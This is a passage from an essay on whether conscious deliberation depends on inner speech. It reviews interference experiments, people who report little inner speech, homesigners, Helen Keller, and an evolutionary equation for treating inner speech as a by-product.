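The auditory-route claim is therefore too narrow. Hearing people do seem to use their speech and hearing systems when they talk to themselves, but that is because speech is the language they learned. A better claim is that people deliberate through whatever language channel lets them produce an utterance, notice it and respond to it. This would cover a hearing woman who asks herself a question and a deaf man who signs one to himself. It might even cover someone who writes down the arguments for and against a job offer and then reads them.

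The broader claim can still be tested. Researchers could ask signers to imagine a sign at an exact moment and, at that moment, show them either the same sign or a different one, as Whitford's group did with syllables. If signers predict their inner signs as speakers predict their inner words, the visual response should change only when the two signs match.

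## What happens when the inner voice is blocked or absent?

If people think partly by talking to themselves, some kinds of thinking should get harder when their speech system is busy. Psychologists test this with verbal interference, in which volunteers keep repeating a word such as "the" while doing another task. But doing two things at once is difficult anyway, so someone who plays chess worse while repeating a word may simply be distracted.

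Researchers therefore need a comparison task that is about as distracting but uses no words, such as tapping a foot. Ideally, they also include a main task that nobody would solve by talking to themselves. The invented scores below, out of 100, show the pattern they look for.

| | Undisturbed | Tapping a foot | Repeating a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles that people solve by talking to themselves | 90 | 80 | 60 |
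| Puzzles that they solve some other way | 90 | 80 | 80 |

Repeating a word does more harm than tapping in the first row but not in the second, so it can't just be the more distracting of the two tasks. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the repeated word depends on which puzzles people are doing. A drop from 90 to 60 would prove very little without these comparisons.

*Verbal interference paradigms* (Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan, 2023) reviewed 101 studies that had at least one control. It concluded that inner speech probably helps people remember and sort things that have obvious names. Inner speech also seems to help people remind themselves what to do and keep track of intermediate results, as in mental arithmetic. There was weaker evidence that it helps people reason about fine visual detail or things that are hard to name, or work out what other people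 believe. The last result fits the evidence from people with severe aphasia, some of whom can still follow what one person thinks another believes.

### Adding, subtracting and adding again

People who alternate between adding and subtracting on a worksheet usually work more slowly than people who only add. This difference is called a switch cost. Emerson and Miyake (2003), in *The role of inner speech in task switching*, found that the switch cost increased greatly when people had to keep repeating something aloud.

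In three further experiments, Emerson and Miyake varied the cues that showed people which task came next, the difficulty of the tasks and the number of tasks. Only the cues changed how much harm the repeated speech did. If the speech had just used up attention, it should have done more harm when the tasks were harder. Emerson and Miyake suggest instead that people cue themselves by silently saying the name of the next task, such as "minus". A plus or minus sign printed beside each sum makes this unnecessary. In similar experiments without such signs, tapping did less harm than repeating a word.

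Laurent, Millot and colleagues (2016), in *Inner speech sustains predictable task switching*, recorded electrical activity from muscles around the larynx to look for the silent cues without blocking them. They found more inner speech when people had to keep track of the task order themselves. Inner speech was more closely connected with the general slowness of handling two tasks than with the delay at each switch, so people may use words more to keep the whole plan in mind than to make each switch.

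Words also seem to help before a task begins. In *Articulatory suppression during instruction encoding impedes performance in choice reaction time tasks*, van ’t Wout and Jarrold (2022) asked 96 people to learn tasks with six arbitrary rules each, such as "press the left key for this picture". People who had to keep talking while they studied the rules did worse on the tasks afterwards.

These results support the aid claim in a form close to the party example, in which silent questions may keep the woman's mind on one thing at a time. They don't support the vehicle claim, because people who couldn't say "minus" to themselves could still switch and follow a plan, though more slowly.

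### Left of the blue wall

A stronger result would be to find a kind of thinking that fails altogether without words. Carruthers proposed a candidate in 2002. He held that people need language to combine the shape of a room with its colours, as in "the long blue wall".

A set of keys is hidden in one corner of a small rectangular room with white walls. Someone who knows which corner, but then shuts her eyes and turns round until she loses her bearings, can still use the room's shape to search. If the keys are in a corner with a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right, she can rule out the two corners where the walls are the other way round. The diagonally opposite corner looks the same as the right one, so she has to guess between them. If one of the short walls is blue, she can tell them apart.

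Rats in a similar box search both matching corners equally often, even when the corners have different patterns and smells. Children of 18 to 24 months also ignore the blue wall, although they use colours and landmarks in other tasks. Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, describe earlier work in which children began to succeed at about six, when many started to say "left" and "right". Among five- to seven-year-olds, success correlated with producing phrases like "left of the orange one", but not with age, vocabulary size or non-verbal intelligence.

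Hermer-Vazquez and her colleagues then tried to make adults search like toddlers. Sixteen students had to find the keys while repeating newspaper articles aloud as they heard them, a task called shadowing. They searched both matching corners, as if the wall were not blue. When they searched in silence, they used the wall. Other students, who clapped along to a rhythm while searching, also used it, although clapping was at least as hard as shadowing.

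Further experiments showed that people who were shadowing could notice and remember colours and use the shape of a room. They failed only when they had to combine the two. The researchers concluded that flexible spatial memory depends on language, which can join any two ideas in one phrase.

Ratliff and Newcombe (2005), in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, suspected that the instructions had caused part of the problem. The original students knew only that they would "see something happening" and should try to notice it, and they always did the shadowing trials first. Some may not have realised they would have to find anything.

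Ratliff and Newcombe repeated the experiment with 19 students and the same vague instructions. Shadowing again made people worse, but they still used the wall, choosing the correct corner on an average of 2.7 of the four trials and its opposite on only 0.8. Another 19 students learned in advance that they would have to find a hidden object, and had one practice trial. In this group, shadowing made no significant difference.

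In a second experiment, 16 students had to picture a large block letter and work their way round its corners, saying "yes" if a corner was at the very top or bottom and "no" if it wasn't. This disrupted their search more than shadowing did, even though it involves far less speech than repeating a newspaper article. The obvious explanation is that the search depends heavily on spatial imagination. If so, clapping was the wrong control, because it occupies neither language nor spatial imagination.

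Creatures without language can also solve the problem. Ratliff and Newcombe cite experiments in which chickens, pigeons, fish and monkeys combined a room's shape with a coloured wall or some other feature. Defenders of the language account have replied that animals usually get long training, which might teach them a special trick. Training doesn't explain why children under two succeeded when researchers made the room four times as large.

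So language may help adults notice that the wall matters, or remember which side of it the keys were on. But a shape and a colour can be combined without language, which weakens the best experimental support for Carruthers's proposal. The 2023 review also found relatively little evidence that people need inner language to combine different kinds of information.

### What does a repeated syllable block?

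Saying "ba, ba, ba" occupies the lips, tongue and larynx, and the brain areas that control them, and makes it hard to rehearse other speech sounds. But the syllables have no grammar or meaning, so they probably make few demands on the language network, which processes both. People can understand a simple written sentence while they repeat a syllable, so their language ability must still be largely working. In *What is the interference in "verbal interference"?*, Gerwien, von Stutterheim and Rummel (2022) therefore ask what the method interferes with.

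The objection matters most when interference has no effect. If a volunteer solves a puzzle just as well while saying "ba", she may still have composed sentences in her head with hardly any imagined sound. Shadowing a newspaper article probably occupies the language network more, but it also takes more attention, so a fair comparison is harder to find.

The objection doesn't help every version of the hypothesis, though. Many supporters say that people become conscious of their thoughts by hearing themselves, and repeating syllables interferes with that inner hearing. If someone can still deliberate normally without the sound of the words, the sound isn't necessary. Supporters who reply that the person still had silent grammar and meaning have given up the claim about hearing and are defending only the claim about language.

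Another problem is that interference takes away someone's usual method without giving her time to find another. A right-handed man writes badly with his left hand, but this does not mean that nobody can write left-handed. People who have never relied much on inner speech should show what other methods are available.

### People who report little inner speech

Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) looked for people with little or no inner speech among 1,037 students and online workers who had filled in a questionnaire about how they think. One item was about thinking problems through by holding a silent conversation with oneself. They recruited 46 people with low scores for inner speech and 47 with high scores. The two groups were similar in age and education.

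All of them did four tasks. They read five words and typed them in the same order. They looked at pairs of pictures, such as a sock and a clock, and judged whether the names rhymed. They alternated between adding three to one number and subtracting three from the next, sometimes with a sign or colour to show which to do and sometimes without. Finally, they judged whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical.

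| Task | More inner speech | Less inner speech | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words recalled in the right position, out of 5 | 3.8 | 3.4 | Yes |
| Rhymes recognised, similar spelling (sock, clock) | 92% | 84% | Yes |
| Rhymes recognised, different spelling (drawer, door) | 84% | 78% | Yes |
| Alternating sums without cues, correct answers | 95% | 93% | No |

The statistical tests combined the word lists and kinds of rhyme, so they don't show that each row is reliable by itself. In the silhouette task, people took longer to tell two dogs apart than to tell a dog from a cat. If silently calling both animals "dog" caused this delay, it should have been shorter in people with less inner speech, but it was the same in both groups.

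The gaps in recall and rhyming disappeared among people who said they had talked aloud during the task. This suggests that speech helps whether silent or aloud, although Nedergaard and Lupyan caution that their groups were too small to test such combinations well. They also can't rule out that the groups differed in something else, such as conscientiousness. But a general lack of effort should have lowered scores on all four tasks.

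The sums are the most interesting result, because interference experiments had shown that people use inner speech to keep track of which operation comes next. Yet without cues, people with little inner speech did about as well as everyone else. Nedergaard and Lupyan suggest that these people have found other strategies that work equally well. Someone might feel a slight leaning to one side for "add" and to the other for "subtract". If they are right, the interference experiments show how most people keep track of a plan, but inner speech isn't necessary for doing so.

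The study also bears on Frankfort's difficulty in imagining how he could choose from a menu without talking to himself. People who reported more inner speech tended to estimate that more people think by talking to themselves, but not that more people see vivid mental images. So people seem to generalise from their own case, which is a reason to doubt anyone's claim, including a philosopher's, that wordless deliberation is inconceivable.

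### Does anyone have no inner speech at all?

Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the name anendophasia for not experiencing inner speech. Jesse Koski described it to BBC Science Focus in *What your life would be like without an inner voice*: "I have no speech or words in my mind whatsoever."

In *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?* (2025), the psychologist Andreas Lind welcomed the results on memory and rhyming but found no compelling evidence that some people lack inner speech. Nedergaard and Lupyan had acknowledged that many people in their low group reported having some. Their experiment compared people with different amounts of inner speech, so it can't show what happens when someone has none.

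Koski's statement doesn't settle the matter either, because people can be wrong about their own experience. Someone may believe that she always thinks in words because she has never considered an alternative. Someone else may not notice that he silently asks himself "where are my keys?" every morning.

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed descriptive experience sampling to reduce such mistakes. A volunteer carries a beeper that goes off at random during her day. At each beep, she notes what she was experiencing just before it. An interviewer later goes through each moment with her and tries to separate what she experienced from what she assumes. If she says, "I was telling myself to buy bread," he asks whether there were any words, and which ones. She may realise that she only pictured the shop. Volunteers get better at this with practice. In *Can inner experience be apprehended in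 high fidelity?*, Hurlburt, Alderson-Day and colleagues combined such reports with brain scans.

The study of students that found inner speech in 26 per cent of moments used this method. People varied widely around that average, from almost constant inner speech to none reported. Other methods give very different results. Hurlburt (2018) compared two teams' estimates of how often inner speech was going on in the split second before a beep. Moore and Schwitzgebel's estimate was about 20 times higher than that of Brouwers and colleagues, who used Hurlburt's method.

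Hurlburt blames questionnaires and quick surveys for such discrepancies, but the gap doesn't show which method is right. Volunteers who have to say exactly which words they heard might stop reporting real but faint inner speech. A careful interview removes some false assumptions but could also introduce the interviewer's own.

Hurlburt later criticised both sides of the dispute about anendophasia. *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* (2026) distinguishes validity, which is whether a questionnaire's scores correlate with what they should, such as rhyming ability, from fidelity, which is whether a description captures what someone experienced. Hurlburt argues that Nedergaard and Lupyan had evidence of validity but drew conclusions about experience. He also disagrees with Lind, because he thinks that people with no inner speech, or almost none, do exist and are probably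 common.

He adds that it may be impossible in practice to tell "none" from "almost none". No realistic number of random beeps could prove that a woman never talks to herself. If she did so in one moment out of 50, twenty beeps would miss it entirely about two times in three, and a hundred would still miss it about one time in eight.

The vehicle claim can be tested without proving this. The claim is that nobody can consciously deliberate without inner speech, so one clear case of someone doing so is enough to refute it, even if that person uses inner speech at other times. The test therefore depends on whether people are right when they report having had a particular thought without words.

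### Thoughts without words or pictures

One of Hurlburt's volunteers was wondering whether her friend would arrive in a car or a pickup truck. She experienced this as a definite question, but wasn't aware of any words or any image of either vehicle. Hurlburt calls this unsymbolised thinking. According to Nedergaard and Lupyan's summary of the research, it occurs in about 22 per cent of samples, almost as often as inner speech.

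If the report is accurate, she had a conscious thought that contained two alternatives but no words. That goes against Prinz, who thinks a thought can become conscious only through something sense-like, and against Jackendoff, who thinks people are conscious of sounds but not meanings. It is also a problem for Bermúdez, but a smaller one, because her thought was about her friend and not about her own thoughts.

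Critics can explain the report in at least three ways. Carruthers could say that the woman wasn't conscious of the thought, but inferred it so quickly that it felt like observation. A man filling a kettle could easily infer that he was thinking about tea, but it is harder to see how the woman could have inferred her thought unless something around her at the time suggested a choice between a car and a truck.

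A second explanation is that she had words or pictures in mind but forgot them before she could write them down. A thought can fade in seconds, and its meaning usually lasts longer than its exact form, just as people often remember what a friend told them but not the words. Because she reports the moment just before the beep, the method reduces this problem, but it can't eliminate it.

The philosophers Agustín Vicente and Fernando Martinez Manrique suggested in 2016 that unsymbolised thinking may involve the same processes as inner speech, without the sound or the feeling of speaking. On this view, the woman's brain began to prepare a sentence such as "Will she bring the truck?" but stopped before she could hear it in her head. Nedergaard and Lupyan consider this possible, but they also consider it possible that some people have more abstract thoughts than others.

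The concept itself is part of the trouble. Hurlburt and his colleagues define unsymbolised thinking largely by excluding feelings, intentions and bodily events, so the category may contain several different things. The question about the truck may have been an unfinished sentence, while a chess player's sudden sense that her bishop is in danger may have nothing to do with sentences.

### What would a person without an inner voice refute?

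Suppose researchers found a woman with no inner speech. The vehicle claim would be false if she could weigh a decision silently, without inner words or signs, know that she was doing so and say afterwards what she had considered. For example, she might compare two flats in her mind, realise that the cheaper one would cost more once she added the train fares, and choose the other. Holding down a job and describing her experiences well wouldn't be enough to refute the claim, because she might make all her decisions on impulse or by talking aloud.

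The aid claim is only that inner speech helps, so it could still be true. The woman might do better with inner speech, or she might have an equally good method of her own, as Nedergaard and Lupyan's volunteers seemed to have for the sums.

Her case would not refute Dennett's subject claim either, because she has learned a language. But it would make his explanation less plausible, because he thinks that talking to oneself brings the abilities to review, rehearse and recollect, and she would have them without the habit. He could reply that she talked to herself aloud as a child, and that this organised her brain before the habit disappeared. To test that reply, researchers would need to know about her childhood, and adults' memories of how they thought at four are not much use.

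Supporters of the vehicle claim could also insist that she has inner speech without being aware of it. Nedergaard and Lupyan concede that their questionnaire can't distinguish producing less inner speech from merely noticing less of it. Their rhyming results give this idea some support. The volunteers with less inner speech still recognised most of the rhymes, and nobody can tell from a picture of a sock that its name rhymes with "clock" without somehow retrieving how both words sound.

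But if the low group had just as much inner speech and only failed to notice it, they should have remembered words as well as everyone else, unless inner speech is useful only when it is noticed. Either way, unconscious inner speech is a poor defense of the hypothesis. According to the vehicle claim, inner sentences are what a person is aware of when she consciously deliberates. If she is aware of her reasons but not of any sentences, the sentences may help produce her thinking, but they don't explain what makes it conscious.

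Abbreviated inner speech is a better defence, because people know from experience that inner speech can be shortened. "The meeting!" may bring a whole problem to mind, and perhaps a practised thinker can do without even those two words. But supporters then have to explain what would still make the thought linguistic without words. One answer is that it would be in a particular language, so a bilingual woman's wordless thoughts would differ depending on whether she was having a conversation in English or Spanish.

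Verbal interference offers another test. Researchers could ask people who report very little inner speech to do the alternating sums while repeating a word or tapping a foot. If they rely on abbreviated or unnoticed speech, repeating a word should hurt their performance more than tapping does, as it does for other people. If both hurt performance equally, these people are probably keeping track in some other way. The test would be less informative about inner speech so abbreviated that it has no sound, since repeating a word might not disturb it.

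## What are people like who grow up without language?

People with aphasia and people who report no inner speech have all learned a language, which may have permanently changed their brains. Young babies and deaf adults who grew up without access to a language have never learned one, so they provide a stronger test of what language adds to a mind.

### What babies see

In 2013, the neuroscientist Sid Kouider and colleagues showed faces to 80 babies aged 5, 12 and 15 months. Each face flashed briefly between meaningless patterns that made it hard to see. In adults, the brain's early response to such a picture grows steadily as the flash gets longer. A later response, from about 300 milliseconds, appears abruptly once the flash is long enough for people to say they saw something. The babies' brains produced a late slow wave with a similar jump. It began after about 750 milliseconds in the older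 babies, but was weaker and began after about 900 milliseconds in the five-month-olds.

The evidence linking late brain activity to conscious seeing comes from adults. Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, recorded from inside the brains of ten patients while words flashed on a screen. Words the patients couldn't see still set off activity in many areas, mostly within 300 milliseconds, but distant areas became coordinated only when the words were visible. A five-month-old therefore seems to have a slow version of the process that makes a sight widely available in an adult's brain. The older babies are less useful as evidence about consciousness without language, because children begin to understand words well before their first birthday.

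It is less clear what the slow wave shows about experience. *Neural dynamics of prediction and surprise in infants*, which found the wave again in 2015, notes that researchers have also linked it to recognition memory. Even in adults, the late response may reflect only conscious access. *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* (2026) describes two proposed markers, a late wave for conscious access and an earlier one, at about 200 milliseconds, for phenomenal consciousness. If these proposals are right, Kouider's results show that babies gain access to a face slowly, but don't show whether or when they experience it.

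Babies also seem to register how well they have seen something. In an experiment in *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* (2016), a face flashed on the left or right of a screen, and the baby looked to one side. After a wait, the face came back on its original side with music and coloured stars. When the first flash had been long enough to see, babies who had looked to the correct side kept looking at their chosen side for longer than babies who had looked to the wrong one. This is a simple kind of self-monitoring that doesn't need words, and it resembles Hampton's finding that monkeys declined memory tests they were likely to fail.

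### Counting without number words

A deaf child whose hearing family doesn't sign may grow up without learning any language. Such children usually invent gestures, known as homesign, which their relatives partly understand. Homesign has some of the structure of a language, including something like a grammatical subject, but the relatives use it only with the deaf person.

*Number without a language model* (Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues, 2011) studied four homesigners in Nicaragua, aged 20 to 29. They had jobs and hearing friends, but none had gone to school regularly. They could rotate shapes in their minds as well as their hearing siblings and friends. Three of the four did better than chance on every test about money, such as judging whether nine 10-unit coins are worth more than a 100-unit note.

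Exact numbers were harder. One homesigner, retelling a cartoon about ten sheep, held up nine fingers. When researchers showed the homesigners cards with up to 20 objects and gave them as long as they liked, they were always right about sets of one, two or three, but only 44 per cent of the time about larger sets. They did no better when they could answer without gestures, for instance by laying out as many counters as the experimenter had, getting 33 per cent of the larger sets right. Hearing adults who had never been to school got 91 per cent right on these matching tasks, and two deaf users of American Sign Language got 94 per cent.

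The homesigners' wrong answers were usually close. When everyone saw the cards for only a second or two, too briefly to count, the homesigners answered correctly for about 31 per cent of the larger sets and the unschooled hearing adults for about 34 per cent. This suggests that the homesigners could estimate about as well as the hearing adults, although they couldn't count. Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow (2013) connect this pattern with two number systems that people share with other animals, one exact for numbers up to three and one approximate for larger numbers.

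The homesigners understood that larger sets have exact sizes, although they had no reliable way to work out what those sizes were. The experimenter put some objects in a box, held up the right number of fingers, and then made a change such as stirring the objects, taking one out or doubling them. When the number stayed the same, the homesigners nearly always repeated the original gesture. When it changed, they never repeated the gesture, and they usually adjusted their answer in the right direction.

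People with severe aphasia can still do sums, but they learned to count while they had language. The homesigners' mistakes with numbers suggest that this may matter a lot. But the cause may be a lack of number words rather than of language as a whole. The Pirahã, a people in the Amazon, make similar mistakes, and they speak a complete language that has no words for exact numbers. Spaepen and colleagues add that a tally system or an abacus might serve as well as number words.

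### Predicting other people's mistakes

Bermúdez claims that nobody could attribute beliefs to other people without language. The usual test of this ability is to ask what someone with a false belief will do. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, used an earlier study's version, which needs hardly any explanation. A homesigner saw three plates of biscuits, chose the plate with the most, and discovered that those biscuits were ceramic. Then a newcomer who hadn't seen any of this arrived, and the homesigner earned a little money for correctly predicting which plate he would choose. In a second task, a matchbox turned out to contain a key, and the homesigner had to predict whether the newcomer would match it with something to light or something to unlock.

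Gagne and Coppola also gave the participants easier tasks. In one, they had to name the picture that the experimenter could see from the other side of the table. In another, the experimenter took an instant photograph of a toy duck on a chair and replaced the duck with a truck before the picture had developed. The participants had to say what the photograph would show.

The researchers compared four homesigners with two other groups in Nicaragua. One was the first generation of users of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children began to create in the late 1970s after a new school in Managua brought them together. The other was hearing adults with little or no schooling. The table shows how many people in each group passed.

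| Task | Homesigners | First signers | Unschooled Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the other person sees | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Photograph of the duck | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
| Ceramic biscuits | 0 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| Key in the matchbox | 0 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners always predicted that the newcomer would act on what they themselves knew, so they weren't guessing. They expected him to avoid the ceramic biscuits, for example. Their difficulty seems to be specific to beliefs, because they had no trouble with the duck, which required them to keep in mind a picture that no longer matched the world.

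But the study compared only four homesigners with eight Spanish speakers. If language made no difference and four of these twelve people were going to pass the biscuit task anyway, all four homesigners would still fail about one time in seven by chance. A larger study supports the result. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) tested 35 deaf children and young people in Peru. All but one passed the photograph task, but only 7 passed one test of false belief and 11 passed the other.

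Half of the Spanish speakers failed the biscuit task even though they had spoken a full language all their lives, so language isn't enough to pass. It is also hard to believe these adults didn't know that people can be mistaken. Perhaps the task partly measures familiarity with this kind of game, which people often acquire at school. The homesigners, like the Spanish speakers, had hardly any schooling.

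In *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?* (2023), the philosopher Begby thinks such tests are misleading. Homesigners catch a person's eye before they gesture, and repeat or change a gesture that the other person hasn't understood. Begby takes this to show that they keep track of what other people know. That seems right about knowledge and ignorance, but repeating a gesture to someone who missed it is easier than predicting what someone will do because of a false belief.

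The best evidence that language itself matters comes from people whose language changed. In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009), the psychologists Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas followed adult and adolescent users of Nicaraguan Sign Language for two years. Those who had learned it as children, when it was still rudimentary, used few signs for mental states such as knowing and thinking. As adults, they failed a test of understanding false beliefs that required little language. Participants whose language developed during the two years also got better at understanding false beliefs. They had already dealt with other people for decades, so social experience alone apparently hadn't been enough.

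Because the same people improved, this is stronger evidence than a comparison between groups, but something else in their lives may also have changed. Five of Gagne and Coppola's first signers had also done the biscuit and matchbox tasks in the study ten years earlier, and they had not improved. So learning more signs may help with some tests of false belief but not others.

The age at which people learn a language also matters. Morgan and Kegl, in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind* (2006), tested 22 deaf people aged 7 to 39 and found that those who first learned to sign after the age of ten had lasting difficulty understanding false beliefs. Yet when these late learners retold a cartoon, they could describe some of what the characters had in mind. Deafness isn't the cause, because deaf children with signing parents come to understand false beliefs at the usual age.

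Bermúdez's claim is therefore too strong, but part of it survives. People without a conventional language respond to what others see and know. They have much more trouble predicting what someone with a false belief will do, and words such as "think" probably help. None of this shows whether they can think about their own beliefs. The homesigners switched to another plate after biting a ceramic biscuit, but this shows only that they then knew the biscuits were fake, and nobody asked them what they had believed before.

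Pyers also disoriented signers and had them search a room like the one with the blue wall. The second generation of signers, who learned a richer form of the language, described positions more consistently than the first and searched more successfully. In National Geographic's *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought*, Pyers says this skill "crucially depends on language". But since fish and chickens can solve similar problems, the result shows at most that words for positions help people.

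### Helen Keller and Ildefonso

A few people who learned a language late have described what their minds were like before. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and was nearly seven when her teacher, Anne Sullivan, began to spell words into her hand. In *The World I Live In* (1908), Keller wrote of the time before Sullivan came, "I did not know that I am." She remembered no hope or anticipation and believed she had never planned or chosen anything.

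Helen Keller remembered anger, satisfaction and desire from her years without language. When she wanted ice cream, she seemed to taste it on her tongue and feel the handle of the freezer turning in her hand. If these memories are accurate, she had experiences but little self-consciousness. They also fit Block's view that food already had a taste for her before she learned to talk about it.

Keller's earlier autobiography, *The Story of My Life* (1903), makes it hard to believe that she never planned. Soon after Sullivan arrived, Keller locked her teacher in a room and hid the key under a wardrobe. Her father had to get Sullivan out through the window with a ladder, which delighted Keller. She could hardly have learned much language by then, yet hiding the key suggests that she expected someone to look for it. But she wasn't entirely without symbols. She had begun to talk before her illness,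 and she used gestures, such as pretending to cut and butter bread when she wanted some.

Keller wrote *The World I Live In* more than twenty years after she began learning language, when she was a graduate and a professional author. She may have added feelings to her memories because she now had names for them. Or she may have thought in touch and movement but later failed to recognise this as thinking, and so remembered a blank.

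In *A Man Without Words* (1991), the sign language interpreter Susan Schaller describes a man who was even older when he learned his first language. Ildefonso, as she calls him, was a deaf Mexican man whom she met in a class in Los Angeles when he was 27. He copied her signs without realising that they stood for anything. Schaller began to teach the sign for "cat" to an imaginary pupil while he watched. Eventually he understood that things have names, and he wept.

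When Schaller later asked Ildefonso about his life before language, he could tell her little except that it had been a dark time. His actions during that time are better evidence, because they don't depend on what he remembers. He had crossed a border and supported himself by working, which would be very difficult for someone who couldn't remember the past or plan for the future. Schaller also met friends of his who had no language and told one another long stories in mime, so they could evidently recall events in order and present them to others.

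### Minimally verbal autistic children

About 30 per cent of autistic people have little or no language. In *Brain function in language and associated networks*, Montaña-Valverde, Linke and colleagues (2026) scanned nine such children and adolescents in Barcelona and compared them with eight others of similar age. They chose participants who lacked language in any form, not just speech, since some people who don't speak can write or sign.

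The researchers measured how closely activity in different parts of the brain rose and fell together while the children were at rest. In the autistic children, the language areas were less closely coordinated with one another, as were parts of the brain involved in memory and in noticing what matters. The visual areas were not affected.

Montaña-Valverde and colleagues argue that this counts against a clean separation between language and thought. They say that people with aphasia lost language after it had shaped their minds, whereas these children are the closest examples of human minds that developed without it. Such children generally have trouble with much more than words, including sorting what they see into categories and understanding pictures. The researchers suggest that language normally helps people combine their experiences into a coherent account of the world.

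The scans don't show this. The autistic children were sedated because they couldn't have lain still for long enough, while the others were awake. Sedation didn't produce the same pattern in a separate set of scans of 15 healthy adults, so it is a less likely explanation, though the researchers accept that they can't exclude it. Nobody was solving a problem during the scans, so the study can't show which areas the children use to think.

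A bigger difficulty is that autism affects much more than language, and most minimally verbal autistic children also have an intellectual disability. Whatever disrupted their language could also have directly disrupted the rest of their thinking. Even in this small group, the children who understood more words didn't always have higher non-verbal intelligence. The child with the highest non-verbal score (85, where the average is 100) understood words about as well as a typical 15-month-old. Two others had lower non-verbal scores but understood words about as well as a four-year-old.

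The homesigners are the most serious problem for the argument. They also grew up without a conventional language, yet they hold jobs, handle money and make friends. So lacking a language can't be enough to cause the autistic children's wide-ranging difficulties. Montaña-Valverde and colleagues could answer that the homesigners had a normal *capacity* for language, which they used to invent their gestures, and that the autistic children lack this capacity. But that would be closer to Macphail's view that the capacity is inborn than to Dennett's view that children get what matters from their culture.

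### What is missing without language

The clearest gaps are in deliberation. Homesigners can't reliably work with exact numbers above three, and they struggle to predict how someone with a false belief will act. Yet they seem to deliberate. Some matched a set of counters by raising one finger for each, then using the fingers to decide how many to put down. This is stepwise thinking with symbols, and they made up the method themselves. Because raising a finger for each counter isn't a sentence, it is hard for a supporter of the vehicle claim to explain the method as thinking in homesign.

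Self-consciousness is harder to judge. Babies can register whether they are likely to be right, but that is much less than thinking of oneself as someone with a past and a future. Keller believed she had lacked this second ability. Her report is the most direct evidence that the ability depends on language, but it is one person's memory of early childhood. Ildefonso's life as a migrant worker suggests that a person can have at least some of this ability without language.

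There is much less reason to think that experience is missing. Keller remembered tastes and anger, and even the five-month-olds' brains responded to faces somewhat as adults' brains do when adults consciously see a face. Homesigners are a problem for Dennett. He could deny that adults with jobs and friends are subjects of experience, but that is very hard to believe. Or he could count homesign as a language, since he never required speech. But then gestures that a child invented, and that her own family only partly understands, would be enough to create a subject. He would have to explain what they do for her that a chimpanzee's gestures could not do for a chimpanzee.

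## By-product, adaptation or reuse

When Dennett called subjectivity a "byproduct" of language, he was making a claim about how our ancestors came to talk to themselves and whether natural selection favoured those who did. Studies of babies and homesigners can't show this history, because they only show how much people can do today without a conventional language. Biologists have an equation that makes such claims exact and shows what evidence would be needed to test them.

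### The claim as an equation

Imagine a prehistoric group in which some people are better than others at talking to their neighbours, and some talk silently to themselves more than others do. Call skill in talking to others L, for language, and the amount of silent talk T. If both differences are partly genetic, the average level of T changes from one generation to the next by this amount:

ΔT = (G_TL × β_L) + (G_TT × β_T)

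The β terms measure direct selection. β_L is how much a person's number of surviving children, relative to the average, rises with each extra unit of L among people with the same T. β_T is the same measure for T among people with the same L. The G terms describe genetic differences. G_TT, the genetic variance of T, is large if people's genes make some of them talk to themselves much more than others. G_TL, the genetic covariance of T and L, is positive if the genes that make people better at talking to others also tend to make them talk to themselves more.

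T is a pure by-product of L if β_T is zero and G_TL × β_L is not. In that case, talking to oneself doesn't affect how many children people have, but the habit spreads because it depends on some of the same genes as a skill that does.

This is the two-trait version of the multivariate breeder's equation. The table applies it to invented numbers, with both traits measured in standard deviations. In every row, G_TT is 0.4 and β_L is 0.1, so an extra standard deviation of skill in talking to others brings 10 per cent more surviving children.

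| History of inner speech | G_TL | β_T | Change in T per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure by-product | 0.2 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Pure adaptation | 0 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| Partly each | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.040 |
| Harmful by-product | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.012 |

In the first row, for example, the change is 0.2 × 0.1 plus 0.4 × 0, or 0.02. At that rate, T would rise by one standard deviation in 50 generations. It would rise just as fast in the second row, where silent talk is a pure adaptation. So even if we knew exactly how fast inner speech had spread, we couldn't tell from that whether it was a by-product.

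In the last row, inner speech spreads although it slightly reduces the number of children people have. *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* illustrates this possibility with an imaginary species whose useful horns are bright white, which attracts predators. If the horns can only grow white, the colour will last as long as the horns are worth the risk. If colour and horns can vary separately, selection will gradually remove the white. Similarly, with a covariance of zero, the harmful inner speech in the last row would decline by 0.008 per generation.

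The equation covers one generation at a time, so its result for the same trait can differ over time. For an exaptation that began as a by-product, β_T starts at zero and later becomes positive.

Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, showed how to estimate direct selection in living populations, in effect by comparing individuals who differ in one trait but are alike in the others. However, the method separates direct from indirect selection only for traits that researchers have measured (Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows, 2014). Suppose that a good memory made people talk to themselves more and also helped them find food, so that they had more children. If nobody measured memory, inner speech would seem to be the reason they had more children, when the reason was their memory.

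Even with good data, it can be unclear whether one trait is a by-product of another. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* reports that selection directly favoured both earlier births and heavier calves in a population of red deer. The researchers couldn't tell whether the two traits shared genes, because they estimated the genetic covariance at −1.78 with a 95 per cent interval from −4.38 to 0.56, which includes zero. Comparable data don't exist for inner speech, since nobody can measure how much people talked to themselves in the Stone Age or how many children they had.

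### When children learn the habit

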